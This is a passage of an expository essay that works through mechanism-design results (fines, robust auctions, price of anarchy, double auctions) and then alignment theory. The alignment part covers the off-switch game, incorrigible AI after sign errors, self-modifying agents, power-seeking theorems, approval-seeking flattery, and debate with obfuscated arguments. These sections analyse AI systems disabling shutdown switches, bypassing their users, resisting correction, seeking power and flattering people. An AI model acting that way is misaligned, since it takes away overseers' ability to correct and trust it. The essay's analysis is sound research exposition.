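Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines cause a different problem, which is that sellers often let small lies pass. In their experiment, the seller chose how much effort to make, high effort made the good worth 260, and the fines were 250. A buyer who announced 240 instead of 260 saved 15 if the seller didn't challenge it. According to the study's *Online Appendix*, buyers told small lies of this kind 54% of the time after high effort, and sellers challenged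 an announcement of 240 only 18% of the time.

Sellers had good reason not to challenge buyers. *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), an earlier version of the study, reports that buyers refused 80% of the offers that followed a challenge. After announcing 240, a buyer who refuses gives up a profit of 15 but costs the seller 745. Buyers will therefore refuse if they are willing to spend slightly more than two cents to take a dollar from someone who has just had them fined. When the players could opt out of the mechanism, most pairs did. Smaller fines didn't solve the problem, because only 34.5% of announcements were then truthful.

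The 2014 version argued that such mechanisms were unlikely to work unless they could withstand retaliation. By 2021, Fehr and colleagues had found a way to use the desire for revenge. In their new mechanism, both players announce a value at the same time, and the seller immediately pays a fine if the announcements differ. If the buyer has lied, the seller has a grievance and has already paid the fine, so challenging the lie costs less. The new mechanism achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency. However, the appendix proves that for some strengths of the desire for revenge, it has a dishonest equilibrium that the old one lacks, so the designer still has to know something about the players' motives.

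### Designing for unknown beliefs

In 1987, the economist Robert Wilson argued that game theory would progress by relying on less and less common knowledge, a view economists call the Wilson doctrine. The rules of an auction may well be common knowledge, but the probabilities one bidder assigns to another's possible valuations rarely are.

In "Robust Mechanism Design" (2005), Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris asked which outcomes a designer can achieve whatever the players believe about each other's values, about each other's beliefs, and so on. They proved that, for a wide class of problems, a designer can do this only if honesty is a best choice for each player whatever the others' true values are, provided the others are honest. If all players know their own values, this is the same truthfulness property that the VCG auction has. The result can fail under additional requirements, for example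 if the players' payments must add up to zero.

By the monotonicity argument, allowing more beliefs can only reduce what the designer can guarantee. In the two-buyer example, the seller can no longer use side bets, because buyers with some beliefs would expect to lose. The best remaining auction sells to the higher bidder for 20 if both bid 20, for 15 if only one does, and for 10 if neither does. It earns 15 on average for every r ≥ 0. At r = 0.2, side bets would have raised this to 17, so not having to know the buyers' beliefs costs the seller 2.

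A designer can sometimes get this kind of robustness without giving anything up. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports a theorem for players whose values are independent single numbers and whose gains are linear in them. For any mechanism in which honesty is best on average, given the players' beliefs, there is another in which honesty is always best and each player's expected gain is unchanged. For those problems, assuming that the designer knows the players' beliefs hides little difficulty. The same survey lists a systematic theory of mechanisms for players who aren't fully rational as an unsolved problem.

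### Players who only learn from experience

Equilibrium is itself a strong assumption, because it requires players to predict each other correctly. Tim Roughgarden found that an important family of guarantees holds without this assumption.

The ratio of selfish to planned travel time at the worst equilibrium is an example of a price of anarchy. The earlier bound of 4/3 applies when no single driver affects travel times. If each driver does affect them, and times still rise linearly with traffic, the bound is 5/2.

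Suppose a road with x drivers takes ax + b minutes, where a and b are at least zero and may differ between roads. Let s be the drivers' current choice of routes and s\* the choice with the lowest total time, and write C(s) and C(s\*) for the two totals. Imagine that one driver switches to their route in s\* while the others stay put. A road that had x drivers then has at most x + 1. If x\* drivers use that road in s\*, adding up these imagined switches over all drivers gives a total of at most

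x\*(a(x + 1) + b)

for each road. For any whole numbers x and x\* from zero upwards,

x\*(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)x\*² + (1/3)x².

Applying this to every road shows that the imagined switches cost at most (5/3)C(s\*) + (1/3)C(s) in total. Roughgarden calls a game smooth if it satisfies an inequality of this form.

In an equilibrium, no driver can save time by switching, so C(s) is no more than the total cost of the imagined switches. Therefore

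C(s) ≤ (5/3)C(s\*) + (1/3)C(s),

which gives C(s) ≤ (5/2)C(s\*).

The proof uses equilibrium only in this last step, to compare each driver's time with the time on one fixed alternative route. Drivers who learn from experience satisfy the same comparison on average once they have no regret relative to the best fixed route. Simple rules achieve this in the long run, for example by gradually favouring routes that have done well. The drivers don't need to know anything about each other's aims, beliefs or rationality. The smoothness inequality holds for every traffic pattern, so averaging it over the rounds gives the 5/2 bound again, even if the drivers never settle into an equilibrium.

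An example with three drivers and six roads shows that no smaller number would work. In the example, each road takes as many minutes to travel as it has drivers.

| Driver | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A1, A3, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all three drivers take their short routes, each needs 2 minutes, for a total of 6. If all take their long routes, each needs 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes, for a total of 15. A driver who switched back alone would share one road with two others and the other road with one, and would still need 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. The long routes are therefore an equilibrium, with a total travel time 15/6 = 5/2 times that of the short routes.

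Replacing equilibrium players with learning players didn't change the worst-case ratio in this case, though it could have weakened the guarantee, because learning players can do everything that equilibrium players can and much more. Bilò (2014), in *On the Robustness of the Approximate Price of Anarchy in Generalized Congestion Games*, reports that Roughgarden proved the same for congestion games in general, as long as costs never fall when traffic increases. For other kinds of game, *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) notes that the smoothness bound can be higher than the true price of anarchy. The method also applies to some auctions. *Learning in Games* (2016) gives a ratio of 1.58 for first-price auctions of a single item, which means that equilibrium and no-regret bidders achieve at least 63% of the best total value.

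The bound is useful only if learning is fast enough. The bound on each driver's average time rises by 1.5 times the average remaining regret. With ten routes and trips of up to 100 minutes, a standard learning rule keeps regret to at most about 11 minutes a day after 100 days, which raises the bound by about 16 minutes. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) warns that slow convergence limits such results in games with many players. *Learning in Games* shows that a broad class of learning rules converges quickly to good outcomes in smooth games.

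### Trade between two people and in large markets

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can ensure that one buyer and one seller trade an item exactly when the buyer values it more, unless the mechanism forces someone to take part or an outsider covers a loss. The result assumes that each person knows only their own value for the item, that the two values are independent, and that either person might value it more.

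VCG payments show where the loss comes from. To make both people honest, the buyer has to pay the seller's value and the seller has to receive the buyer's value. Someone else must supply the difference, which is the entire gain from the trade. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best mechanism without a subsidy allows a trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's, and it achieves about 84% of the possible gain.

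The impossibility result depends on the assumption that the traders' values are independent. If the values are even slightly correlated, a designer could in theory cover the loss with Crémer and McLean's side bets. But this works only if the traders accept enormous bets and the designer knows their beliefs precisely, so the theorem for independent values is probably the better guide to real bargaining.

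Adding traders reduces the loss more reliably. In a double auction, m buyers and m sellers submit bids, and the auctioneer sets a price at which supply equals demand. Buyers still bid less than their true values, and sellers ask for more than theirs, to move the price in their favour. In *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994) proved that in any equilibrium the misreporting shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, and the share of possible gains from trade that the market loses shrinks at least as fast as 1/m².

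A rough calculation explains these rates. One trader's bid sets the price with a probability of only about 1/m, so exaggerating brings little benefit and risks missing a profitable trade. Traders therefore exaggerate by only about 1/m, and the market misses only trades that would gain about 1/m or less. Only a few traders have values that close to the price, however large the market is, so the total loss is also about 1/m. The total gain from trade grows in proportion to m, so the lost share is about 1/m².

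The impossibility result still holds for a thousand buyers and sellers, but it hardly matters. The assumption that traders in a large market accept the price as given is therefore false but hides very little difficulty. The proof covers independent values. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2018), in *Price Discovery*, list later convergence results for values that are correlated or that depend on other traders' information, but note that these apply to large numbers of traders and come without worked examples.

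An exchange can run a double auction without knowing anyone's beliefs, as Wilson wanted, but the 1/m² rate at which the auction's inefficiency shrinks assumes that the traders are in equilibrium. If the exchange instead fixes the price in advance, honesty is always best and the result no longer depends on equilibrium. However, the numbers of willing buyers and sellers will then differ by about √m by chance, and the surplus traders cannot trade. A working-paper version of the study by Rustichini and colleagues gives the resulting loss as about 1/√m of the possible gains. With 10,000 traders on each side, ignoring constants, that is 1%, compared with one part in 100 million for the double auction.

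## Alignment results that assume rational agents

Like mechanism designers, alignment theorists often assume that everyone involved is rational, both the AI system and the person it works for.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0.

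Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and only the human knows which. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A perfectly rational human allows the good action and vetoes the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The human's choice gives the robot free information, which can't make a rational decision-maker worse off.

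If the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth 6(1 − p) − 4p = 6 − 10p. Waiting is still better than acting when p is below 0.4. Assuming a rational human is therefore not conservative for the claim that the robot will wait, but in this example the claim holds up to a fairly high error rate.

How reliable the human must be depends on the robot's confidence. If the robot believes the action is good with probability q, and q is at least 1/2, waiting is worth 10q − 10p and acting is worth 20q − 10. Waiting is better only if the human's error rate, p, is below 1 − q, the probability that the robot is wrong to act. A robot that is 99% sure will wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time, and a robot that is certain the action is good has no reason to wait for anyone who ever errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result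 for a version in which the human first communicates a preference: if the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. As with Doyle's controllers, no single margin covers every case, although each case has one.

Whether the robot should wait for the human also depends on which mistakes the human makes, not just how often. A robot that would otherwise act should wait exactly when the actions the human would veto are harmful on average. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.5, +55 with probability 0.1 and −10 with probability 0.4, so acting is still worth 2 on average. If the human's only mistake is to veto every +1, they are wrong half the time, yet waiting is worth 5.5. If they instead wrongly veto only the +55, they are wrong just 10% of the time, but waiting is worth 0.5, which is less than acting.

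Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of human error makes the second kind of human very unlikely. In their model, the human allows an action worth U with probability

1/(1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 2, the human wrongly vetoes about 38% of actions worth 1 but fewer than 1% of those worth 10. People who reject unfamiliar but very valuable ideas don't fit this model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption and works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error. The choice then depends on five statistics.

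The game also assumes that asking the human doesn't reduce the payoff. For the robot that is 99% sure, waiting for a perfect human is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 9.8, so the robot will act if the delay reduces the payoff by more than 0.1. The game further assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that a robot with another source may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

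An AI system that has the same goals as its user still has a reason to accept the user's veto if the veto carries information the system lacks and that information is worth more than the mistakes and delays that come with the veto.

### When the AI's own uncertainty is wrong

The calculation above uses the robot's beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.6, but the robot believes the probability is 0.99, and both know that the human errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it acts. Acting yields 2 on average, while waiting would have yielded 5.5.

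*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove an AI's incentive to obey. In its example, the AI can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and so whether the risky option is worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the AI maximizes 2 + 52θ instead. It then expects the risky option to yield either 2 or 54. Both are better than the safe option or shutting down, so the AI takes the risky option whatever the human says about θ.

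The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and these contribute −50 × 0.05 = −2.5 to the average. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so the average is negative whatever the human does. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the AI decides for itself whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the human can order the safe option and press the button if the AI takes the risky one, which makes the average 0.9.

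Hard-coding also fails if the AI can reach its goal by a route that avoids the button. Carey considers giving the AI the same reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. The AI then avoids the button if doing so brings even a trivial benefit, such as reusing the button's parts, but not if doing so brings a trivial disadvantage.

The earlier theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the AI's beliefs about θ are correct. Carey objects that a shutdown button exists for situations where the other safeguards have failed, including when the prior or reward function is wrong. Assuming a correct prior therefore hides the difficulty the button was meant to deal with. The incentive to obey still holds for errors the AI knows it might be making. For other errors, the designer needs a safeguard with weaker assumptions, such as one small shutdown module that engineers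 can verify separately.

### When both sides have private information

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the human rational and the goal shared. In one of their examples, an assistant has some code that might delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

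| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1. The assistant can raise the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of policies, so the optimal assistant sometimes acts without asking the user, even though the user is rational and shares its goals.

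If the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it had, the user could make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. In general, if one side knows everything relevant that the other does, it can safely make all the decisions. *Human Control* (2023) similarly lists conditions under which an AI that learns its user's goals will shut down when it should. One condition is that the AI knows what the user has observed, but here it doesn't.

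Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less, the opposite of what a designer would expect. If the user in this example doesn't know the version either, it is optimal for the assistant to always ask and the user to always approve, for an average payoff of 0.5. Telling the user the version raises the best average to 1.75 but makes it optimal for the assistant to bypass them. Garber and colleagues prove that more information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but that giving the human more information, giving the AI less, or adding a limited communication channel can each make the AI defer less. Because the best payoff is a maximum over policies, assuming less information or communication gives a conservative estimate of it. Neither assuming less nor assuming more is reliably conservative for deference, which depends on which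 policy is optimal.

In the version where the user knows nothing, the assistant's deference is also worthless, because the user approves everything. A designer who measures only how often an AI asks for permission could mistake this deference for good oversight.

### Agents that can change themselves

An AI system that can disable its off switch may also be able to rewrite its own program. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a perfectly rational agent would use this ability to harm itself. Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, with one that always returns the maximum score.

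The answer depends on how the agent evaluates its future:

| How the agent evaluates a change | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have afterwards | Gives itself a permanent maximum score |
| By its current utility function, ignoring the effect on its later choices | Is indifferent, so may damage itself by accident |
| By its current utility function, including that effect | Makes only changes that keep its behaviour optimal |

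With the design in the last row, the chess agent would foresee that its altered self would stop trying to win, which its present self counts as a loss. Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version of such an agent acts as well as the original would have. They assume the agent can change itself in any way at any time. Real agents have fewer options, so this assumption is conservative for the claim that self-modification does no harm.

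The assumption of perfect rationality is not conservative. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) considers an agent whose choices are worth at most ε less than the best available ones, where worth is total discounted reward and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the largest possible discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the permitted error ε is 0.1. An agent could collect the full reward for 44 steps and then turn itself into an agent that never collects any. At the start, the rewards it gives up are worth only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, so the plan is within the permitted error. But the loss grows as it gets closer, to about 1 after 22 steps and 10 after 44, which is everything the agent could still have earned.

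An agent that can't rewrite itself, and whose every choice meets the same standard, doesn't have this problem. When it chooses again at step 45, it may lose at most 0.1, measured from that step. The early version of a self-modifying agent makes that later choice in advance, when it discounts the future so heavily that even a total loss looks negligible.

In general, the expected loss after t steps can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The exponential growth comes from the discounting, so one small mistake can cause it without errors building on each other. If the agent instead weighted every step of a fixed period equally, a late loss would count in full from the start, and the same argument would limit it to ε. Tětek and colleagues note that the deterioration is harmless if people care about discounted reward itself. It matters if the designers introduced discounting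 only to make planning easier.

Errors of knowledge, by contrast, cause losses with a limit that doesn't rise over time. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) at any time, or 0.2 if ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. It judges every change by its nearly correct goal, so it preserves that goal. A 1% error in its beliefs about what will happen next can cause a larger loss, up to about 1.65 out of 10.

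These results describe the worst case, and an agent that makes small random errors might never make the damaging change. They also assume that no human can correct the agent. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent built to their safe design would resist correction if its goal were wrong, because a new goal looks bad when judged by the old one. Perfect rationality protects a bad goal as effectively as a good one. An agent without perfect rationality should still foresee the effects of changing itself and judge them by its current goal, but its performance is no longer guaranteed to last.

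### Power-seeking theorems

Keeping a goal helps an agent achieve it, and staying switched on helps with many goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues made this idea precise by proving that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose one of nine other final outcomes. For any assignment of rewards that ranks shutdown first, swapping shutdown's reward with that of each other outcome in turn gives nine assignments that favour staying on. Staying on is therefore optimal for 90% of reward assignments.

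The most obvious objection is that no trained system follows an optimal policy, and Turner is among those who raised it. His later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), states in its abstract that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. Theorems about optimal policies could overstate or understate the risk from such agents, so this gap could have made the theorems useless for assessing trained systems.

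The later paper shows that it wasn't. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing a parameter, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose the agent in the example chooses at random but favours higher rewards. Averaged over all the ways of assigning the same ten rewards to the ten outcomes, it picks each outcome equally often, so it still avoids shutdown 90% of the time. So does an agent that always picks the outcome with the lowest reward. The argument requires only a procedure that responds to the rewards, regardless of which outcome has each one.

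The optimality assumption therefore hid little difficulty. It is harder to defend the assumption that counting reward functions is informative about the goals that training produces. Suppose training makes each assignment that ranks shutdown first 1,000 times as likely as each of the others. With nine other outcomes, the agent then prefers shutdown with probability 1,000/1,009, or about 99%. With a million other outcomes, the probability is only about 0.1%. Whether the agent is likely to prefer shutdown depends on whether the factor by which training favours it exceeds the number of other outcomes, and the theorems address only that number.

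*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to close this gap by counting only the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour in training. Many different goals may fit that behaviour but can favour different actions in new situations, and the paper argues that the incentive to seek power reappears there. This argument assumes that the agent learns a goal during training. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner also reaches a conditional conclusion, that learned policies tend to seek power insofar as they optimize the reward function used to train them.

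In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish a claim strong enough to show that power-seeking AI is an existential risk. The small example supports part of this criticism, because an agent that stays on picks one of nine other outcomes, none of which has to involve power over people. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a middle position, that such results have more predictive value when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. The power to bring about any outcome would let an agent achieve whatever it wanted, so it would be useful for almost any goal, but a smaller gain in power might not help with a particular goal.

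### Inferring what people want

Designers could avoid giving an AI system bad goals if it could learn good ones by watching people. To do this, the system would need a model of how people's choices relate to their preferences, and so does the off-switch robot. If the robot assumes that the human errs 20% of the time, a veto lowers its probability that the action is good from 60% to 27%. If it assumes an error rate of 50%, the probability stays at 60% after a veto, and the robot has no reason to obey.

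Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone can't supply this model. Suppose Ana always takes tea instead of coffee. She may prefer tea and choose well, prefer coffee and always choose what she likes least, or have no preference and take tea out of habit. All three predict the same choices, however long anyone watches. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. The second explanation reverses both the preference and the way of choosing, which makes it barely longer to describe than the first, and the third is simpler than both.

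We can solve this problem completely if we assume that Ana is rational, but it is unsolvable if we assume nothing about how she chooses. In practice, we need to know how accurate an assumption has to be. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that small, adversarially chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but that under reasonable conditions the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of human behaviour.

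Both results make sense in the model of human error from the off-switch game. If Ana takes tea with probability P, the model implies that tea is worth

β ln(P/(1 − P))

more to her than coffee. With β = 1, raising P from 60% to 61% changes the inferred difference from 0.41 to 0.45. Raising P from 99% to 99.99% is a similar change in behaviour, but it doubles the inferred difference from 4.6 to 9.2, and the difference grows without limit as P approaches 100%. If P stays between 10% and 90%, a small error in P changes the result by at most about 11 times as much. The linear guarantee therefore needs choices that are never almost certain.

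Irrationality can also make preferences easier to infer. A perfectly rational person who prefers tea always takes it, however weak the preference. A person who sometimes errs does so less often when the preference is strong, so their error rate reveals its strength. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that when the robot had the correct model of a person's irrationality, some kinds improved inference and others harmed it. Wrongly assuming the standard kind of random error did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one case, a short-sighted person headed for a nearby reward because they couldn't see a more distant one. A robot that assumed they could see both would conclude that the distant reward wasn't much better.

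Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study how wrong such a model can be in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). The discount factor shows why this matters. Suppose a person takes a prize worth 10 today over another prize in 50 days. If their daily discount factor is 0.99, the later prize must be worth less than 10/0.99⁵⁰, or about 16.5. If it is 0.9, the later prize could be worth as much as 1,940. An error of less than 10% in the assumed discount factor changes the upper limit on the later prize's value more than a hundredfold, and the effect grows exponentially with the delay.

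Inference still works for choices that the assumed model describes well. Better models of human behaviour can improve it, but they require evidence or assumptions beyond the observed choices.

### Learning from approval with the wrong model

An AI system can also misunderstand the feedback that trains it. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models a system that seeks approval and can either answer honestly or flatter the user. A system with a correct model of the feedback would learn the approval rate for each kind of answer and choose the kind with the higher rate. In the paper's main example, the system instead assumes that the two rates always add up to 100%, as if honesty and flattery were opposite ends of one scale.

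Suppose users approve 90% of honest answers and 70% of flattering ones. A system that always flatters sees 70% approval and infers that honesty would get only 30%, so it keeps flattering. A system that is always honest sees 90% approval, infers 10% for flattery, and stays honest. Occasional honest answers don't correct the flattering system. If a quarter of its answers are honest, its best estimate of the approval rate for flattery is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.55, which still favours flattery. It would switch to honesty only if more than a third of its answers were honest.

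Honesty is 20 percentage points more popular in every row of this table, but the wrong model leads to three different results:

| Approval of honesty | Approval of flattery | With a correct model | With the one-scale model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | Honest | Either, depending on past behaviour |
| 60% | 40% | Honest | Honest |
| 40% | 20% | Honest | Alternates between the two |

In the last row, each kind of answer gets so little approval that the other always seems better. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only stable behaviour exactly when users approve more than half of honest answers and fewer than half of flattering ones. With a correct model, it is enough that users approve honest answers more often than flattering ones.

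Assuming a correct model therefore hides some difficulty, but the guarantee still holds under a stricter condition that designers could try to meet. The threshold of one half comes from the assumption that the rates add up to 100%, so other wrong models would have different thresholds. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models matched their predictions. They call such failures "structural necessities", which overstates the theorem because it applies only to systems with this particular misconception.

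### Goals that are almost right

Even a system that learns from good feedback will probably end up with a slightly wrong goal. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how bad the result can be if the system then optimizes that goal without limit. In the paper's simplest model, training guarantees that the system and its designers assign the same value to all but a small fraction of possible states.

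Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches. The designers value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. A system that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 will cause a crash. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so a system could agree with its designers about 99.9999% of them and still prefer the worst one. They prove that if the designers don't consider any state perfect, only complete agreement guarantees that the system won't prefer the worst state. In a model with continuously varying states, no level of agreement short of perfection is enough, because the system's values can have an arbitrarily thin spike at the worst state.

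This doesn't contradict the earlier bound of 2Kε for optimizing in a wrong model, because that bound assumes a limit on the size of every error. Cross and colleagues limit how often the system and its designers disagree, but not how strongly. An average error rate is therefore a poor safety test for a strong optimizer, even if it describes everyday performance well.

A system's objective can also include all the right attributes but weight them wrongly. Suppose people value a restaurant at 2a + b, where a is customer satisfaction and b is the number of meals, and the budget requires a + b = 10. They would choose a = 10, for a value of 20. A system that maximizes a + 2b would choose b = 10, which people value at only 10. Including both attributes ensures that the system doesn't waste resources, but not that it strikes an acceptable balance.

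The theorems show that catastrophic goals exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that they do not show how likely training is to produce one. They also describe their thin spike as unnatural. The prediction of disaster also depends on the assumption of unlimited optimization. A system that tried 1,000 random settings of the 20 switches and kept the one it ranked highest would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the crash, while one that could work out its highest-ranked setting directly would always choose it. Cross and colleagues recommend research on designs such as quantilizers, which pick at random from, say, the top 1% of options. In this example, that would reduce the chance of a crash to about 1 in 10,000. The warning about the test still applies to weaker optimizers, because the bad goals still pass it.

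### Using several misaligned systems

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that some weighted average of the systems' goals is close to the user's, and drops the requirement that any single system's goal be close.

Suppose a doctor consults two AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. For a certain patient, drug X is worth 8 and drug Y is worth 10. Each system shares the doctor's concern for the patient but adds a bonus of 3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug:

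| | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 8 | 10 |
| System sponsored by X's maker | 11 | 10 |
| System sponsored by Y's maker | 8 | 13 |
| Average of the two systems | 9.5 | 11.5 |

The average exceeds the doctor's values by 1.5 for both drugs, so it ranks them as the doctor does. In one version of the game, the doctor tests both systems and then uses only the better one. If both gave advice that led to drug X, the second system could raise its own score from 8 to 13 by advising honestly, because the doctor would then choose it. Bad advice from both systems is therefore not an equilibrium.

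The same reasoning works in general. If the user gets less than a perfectly aligned system would provide, switching to the aligned system's advice would raise the weighted average of the other systems' scores. At least one of those systems would then gain by offering that advice, and the user would choose it. When the average only approximates the user's goal, the user does nearly as well as with an aligned system.

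If X's maker sponsored both systems, each would prefer drug X and neither would have a reason to change. The theorem therefore assumes that the systems' errors differ enough to cancel, instead of assuming that one system is aligned. If 100 systems have independent errors of typical size 10, their average has an error of about 1. But if all of them also share an error of 5, perhaps because they learned from similar data, averaging doesn't remove it.

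Collina and colleagues tested this assumption by rephrasing a prompt 100 times and having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under each version. The best weighted average of these judgements matched those from the original prompt much better than any single version did. The versions' errors were probably scattered more evenly around the right answer than those of real products would be, because every version was a paraphrase of the original prompt. A test on opinion surveys is more informative because it used answers from real people. A mixture of models could again match people better than any single model.

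Another version of the theorem does not require a fully rational user. It assumes that the user reports their current estimates truthfully and chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always the best one. The user still does nearly as well as they would with an aligned system, provided such a system could have taught them roughly what each action is worth. But the AI systems or their makers must still play an equilibrium. The theorem would not cover systems that learned to coordinate their advice, even if their errors cancelled perfectly.

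## Debate between AI systems, from unlimited to limited debaters

The doctor in the previous example could test two AI systems and keep the better one, but this only works when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. For questions where they can't, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems on a game in which one system's win is the other's loss. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

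### Counting primes by debate

Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. Bob picks the half where her number is wrong, and she splits that half in the same way:

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Her claims for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
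| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair adds up and that 15 = 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but at least one half of a false total must also be false. If she had said six and split it correctly, Bob would have had nothing to dispute.

A debate over how many primes there are up to 2^1000 takes 1,000 rounds, and the judge only has to do some additions and one primality check. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2^500 steps.

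"AI Safety via Debate" proves that with optimal play, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class solvable with polynomial memory. A judge who checks one system's answer without an opponent can decide only problems in NP, where correct solutions are quick to check. The proof uses the standard fact that every PSPACE problem can be written as a game between two players, Alice and Bob, that ends in a quick test. The answer is "yes" exactly when Alice has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next move, and so on until the test accepts. Alice therefore has a winning strategy in the debate exactly when the answer is "yes".

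This result depends on Bob always knowing which half is false. In the larger game, he would need the true number of primes in each half, which could take about 2^500 steps to find. Irving and colleagues say that they allow the debaters unlimited computation, and they present the theorem as an analogy.

By the monotonicity argument, assuming that the liar has unlimited computation is conservative, but assuming the same of the honest debater is not. In practice both are limited, so the argument doesn't settle whether the honest debater still wins.

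### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems in which people played the debaters and the judge. Barnes and Christiano found remedies for several dishonest tactics. One tactic was to use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued.

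They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion, in which both debaters know that some step is wrong but neither knows which.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't. Alice divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong, but not which range contains a factor. If he had to narrow the range down to the smaller factor by guessing, he would need about 1,000 correct guesses in a row.

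Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, and saw no feature that reliably distinguished these from honest arguments.

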